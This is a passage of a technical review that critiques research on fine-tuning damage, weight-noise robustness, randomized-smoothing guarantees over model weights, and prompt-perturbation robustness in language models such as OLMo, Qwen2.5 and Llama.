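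They also observed catastrophic overtraining in a real model. They fine-tuned public checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences between answers, and tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion pre-training tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one with 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint had been the best of the three before fine-tuning, but its results fell to the level of a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens.

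When they instead taught OLMo-1B to handle images, longer pre-training kept improving its score on the new task. The damage appeared on other tests, such as PIQA, which measures everyday physical reasoning. A developer who checks only the new skill could miss it.

Springer and colleagues found no catastrophic overtraining in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B was trained on up to 3,000 tokens per parameter, and the harm began at around 2.5 trillion tokens. If the onset depended only on tokens per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at about 17 trillion tokens, but whether the harm appears there is unknown. The OLMo-1B checkpoints come from a single run, so the falling learning rate may account for part of that result.

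Watts and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by fine-tuning SAM and AdamW models until both had learned the new task equally well, then measuring how much their loss on pre-training text had risen. For 60-million-parameter models trained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on code, the rise was about 0.1 nats for SAM and 0.5 for AdamW. For OLMo-2-1B, extra training with SAM reduced the drop in benchmark performance by 31% after fine-tuning on MetaMath, by 22% after StackMathQA and by 35% after Tülu-3, a set of instructions. The paper's results section reports an improvement on all four datasets, including MusicPile, a collection of music-related text, but its conclusion says that SAM didn't reduce forgetting on MusicPile.

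The 60-million-parameter models that were less sensitive to noise also forgot less. Models trained with higher peak learning rates or shorter annealing showed the same pattern. This supports using a noise test to compare training recipes, but not to predict how much a model will forget in a particular fine-tuning run.

### Does noise damage limit fine-tuning damage?

Chen and colleagues claim that the damage from Gaussian noise is an "empirical upper bound" on the damage from benign fine-tuning. They reason that fine-tuning aims to improve the model, so it should harm existing abilities less than random noise does. They tested this by fine-tuning the 127-million-parameter models from their comparison of training methods. They report that the models that lost less under noise also lost less after fine-tuning, and that the GO model lost least.

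That agreement is about how the models rank, and models can rank the same on two measures without one measure limiting the other. The reasoning also has a gap, because fine-tuning aims to improve performance on the new task, and nothing in the training objective protects old abilities unless the new data happens to exercise them.

In the quadratic approximation, a step of length r in a direction with curvature κ raises the loss by ½κr². For random noise, κ is on average the Hessian trace divided by the number of weights. A trace of 1,600 fits the AdamW model's noise test and gives an average κ of about 0.000013. A fine-tuning step of the same length as the noise therefore raises the loss more than the noise does if its κ is larger than this average.

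The bound is still plausible for strong noise, because fine-tuning usually moves the weights much less, but whether it holds depends on the run. Noise with σ = 0.01 moves this model a distance of 113, while a fine-tuning run that changes a typical weight by 0.0001 moves it 1.1. At about a hundredth of the distance, the fine-tuning direction would need about 10,000 times the average curvature to do as much damage as the noise.

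Chen and colleagues' own plots for Qwen2.5-7B show the limits at equal length. They took three fine-tuned versions of the model and extended each change to the length of the random noise:

- Toward Qwen2.5-7B-1M, the developer's own further-trained version, the safety score behaved much as it did in random directions.
- Toward a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, the basin was narrower and its edges were steeper.
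- Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data was the clearest exception, because safety collapsed quickly while other abilities remained intact.

The paper calls only the first of these benign, because its data resembled the original training data. If "benign" means a direction in which the model behaves as it does under noise, the claim is nearly true by definition. The 127-million-parameter test used Alpaca, which is labeled ordinary fine-tuning rather than benign in the Qwen experiment, so the evidence and the claim cover somewhat different cases.

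### How one direction can be ruinous

In Chen and colleagues' models, worst-case steps destroyed every tested ability, while random steps of the same length did no visible harm.

One large eigenvalue among many small ones is enough to produce this contrast. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights and a Hessian trace of 2,000. One direction has an eigenvalue of 50, and the rest of the trace is spread evenly over the others, at about 0.0000003 each. Noise with σ = 0.01 has a length of about 837, but its component along the sharp direction is typically 0.01. That component raises the loss by 0.0025 nats on average, out of a total predicted rise of 0.1.

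A step straight along the sharp direction does the same 0.1 nats of damage at a length of 0.063. The random step is about 13,000 times longer. In general, the ratio between the two lengths is

√(d · λ_max / tr H)

where d is the number of weights and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. It equals 1 only if the loss curves equally in every direction.

The cliff is therefore less surprising than it looks in the plots. For a step of length 837 along the sharp direction, the quadratic approximation predicts damage of more than 17 million nats. That number is meaningless as a forecast, but it shows that the model would break long before the step was complete. Almost any large network would fail in a comparison at equal length, so the cliff is little help in judging whether one model is more vulnerable than another. The length at which each model first breaks would be more useful.

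The noise test can't determine how long a step must be to cause damage. In this example, removing the eigenvalue of 50 would lower the average rise from 0.1 to 0.0975 nats, a difference that sampling error could easily hide. But a damaging step would then have to be thousands of times longer, because every remaining direction is nearly flat.

### A guarantee that covers every direction

Chen and colleagues derive a guarantee for worst-case changes from the average result under noise. They use randomized smoothing, a technique that earlier researchers developed to certify classifiers against altered inputs, and apply it to weights. Let p(θ) be the average benchmark score of noisy copies of a model with weights θ, on a scale from 0 to 1. If any process changes the weights to θ′, then

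p(θ′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(θ)) − ‖θ′ − θ‖/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The noisy copies form two clouds of points, one around θ and one around θ′. If the centers are close together compared with σ, the clouds overlap, so their average scores can't differ much. The least favorable case is a flat boundary perpendicular to the line joining the centers, with a score of 1 on one side and 0 on the other. If the average score around θ is 0.9, this boundary is 1.28σ from θ, and moving the center onto it reduces the average to 0.5.

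For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, Chen and colleagues take σ = 0.003 and a smoothed safety score of at least 0.9. The guaranteed score then falls to 0.5 at a distance of

1.28 × 0.003 ≈ 0.0038

At a distance of 0.01, the guarantee is only 0.02. Noise with σ = 0.003 across some 7.6 billion weights has a length of about 260, roughly 68,000 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to 0.5.

The guarantee must cover the worst direction, and the noise has a standard deviation of just 0.003 along any one direction, so the noise's great total length doesn't extend the guarantee. A total distance of 0.0038 would allow a change of 0.00000004 in every weight if all changed equally, or a change of 0.0038 in a single weight.

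Ordinary fine-tuning is far outside this range. A typical change of 0.00001 per weight, which is small for a real run, gives a distance of about 0.87. Keeping the guaranteed score at 0.5 over that distance would require a smoothed score of 0.9 at σ = 0.68. No known language model would work with that much noise, which is 34 times the size of a typical weight of 0.02. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is loose and point out that it improves in proportion to σ, but a basin ten times as wide would raise the guaranteed distance only to 0.038.

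Within its tiny range, the guarantee holds regardless of the Hessian, the training data or the intentions of whoever changed the weights. It also applies to quantization if the total rounding error is small enough. Beyond that range, a low guaranteed score means only that the theorem can't rule out failure.

But the guarantee covers the average score of noisy copies, not the score of the changed model as a developer would normally use it. To benefit from it, the developer would have to add fresh noise before running the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that a single noisy copy is enough in practice, and cite a theorem that limits how far one copy's score can stray from the average. That limit depends on how fast the score can change with the weights. With greedy decoding and right-or-wrong scoring, the score can jump, so there is no finite rate to put into the formula.

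A benchmark also covers only its own questions. Even a high guaranteed score on AdvBench wouldn't promise safe answers to requests outside it.

### From changed weights to changed prompts

Chen and colleagues argue that some prompt changes are equivalent to weight changes, but their argument is limited to the same small range. They treat a replaced token as a change to the embedding matrix, and replace ‖θ′ − θ‖ in the smoothing formula with the combined distance between the old and new token vectors.

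With σ = 0.003 and a smoothed score of 0.9, the guarantee again falls to 0.5 at a distance of 0.0038. If each token vector has 3,584 entries of typical size 0.02, two unrelated vectors are about 1.7 apart, more than 400 times too far for the guarantee to cover replacing one with the other. Chen and colleagues note that some pairs, such as a word with and without a leading space, are often much closer together. They also say that only a small fraction of substitutions have a negligible effect, and that the others must have an effect for a model to respond differently to different prompts.

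The argument has another weakness, even as a heuristic for the first layer. Changing a token's row in the embedding matrix alters every occurrence of that token, whereas an attacker can change just one. The formula therefore offers no useful protection against most jailbreaks, even for a model that does well in a noise test.

In *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to connect the two kinds of robustness by experiment. They compared three related models: Llama-7B, its instruction-tuned version Alpaca-7B, and Beaver-7B, which had further training on human preferences. They misspelled words, swapped them or replaced them with synonyms in 1,000 questions, then scored the answers with a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. The average score fell by 7.81% for Llama, 7.80% for Alpaca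 and 10.98% for Beaver.

Wang and colleagues also plotted how the three models responded to changes in their weights, and concluded that robustness declines as fine-tuning proceeds. Their one paragraph on the plots gives no measured widths. In it, they describe Llama as less flat than Alpaca, and Alpaca as less flat than Beaver. That would normally mean Beaver tolerates noise best, which is the opposite of their conclusion, so the wording may be reversed.

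The prompt results support only part of the conclusion, since Llama and Alpaca tie, and they tie only when losses are reported as percentages. Under the heaviest misspelling, Llama's score fell from 22.6 to 15.7 and Alpaca's from 37.2 to 27.7, so Alpaca lost more points but a smaller share of its original score. Beaver lost the most on either measure, but one fragile model is weak evidence that robustness to weight noise is linked to robustness to prompt changes.

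More recent work makes a single ranking of prompt robustness look doubtful, because the ranking can change with the measure, as it can with loss and accuracy under weight noise. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, applied six kinds of text change to four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models. In the smallest GPT-2 model, replacing 30% of the tokens at random raised the loss from 3.92 to 8.57 nats, while replacing 30% of the characters raised it to 7.21. But the character changes altered the generated text more, with a divergence of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.58 for the token changes.

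Chan and colleagues also compared random token replacements with replacements chosen to raise the loss, at the same positions in the text. The chosen replacements did more harm in all six models. Testing with random typos therefore underestimates the harm a deliberate attack on the prompt can do, much as testing with random noise underestimates the harm from the worst-case direction in the weights. They didn't add weight noise, so their results don't show whether models that tolerate one kind of random change also tolerate the other. Measuring a critical noise scale for each of the six models would be a first test that takes little compute.
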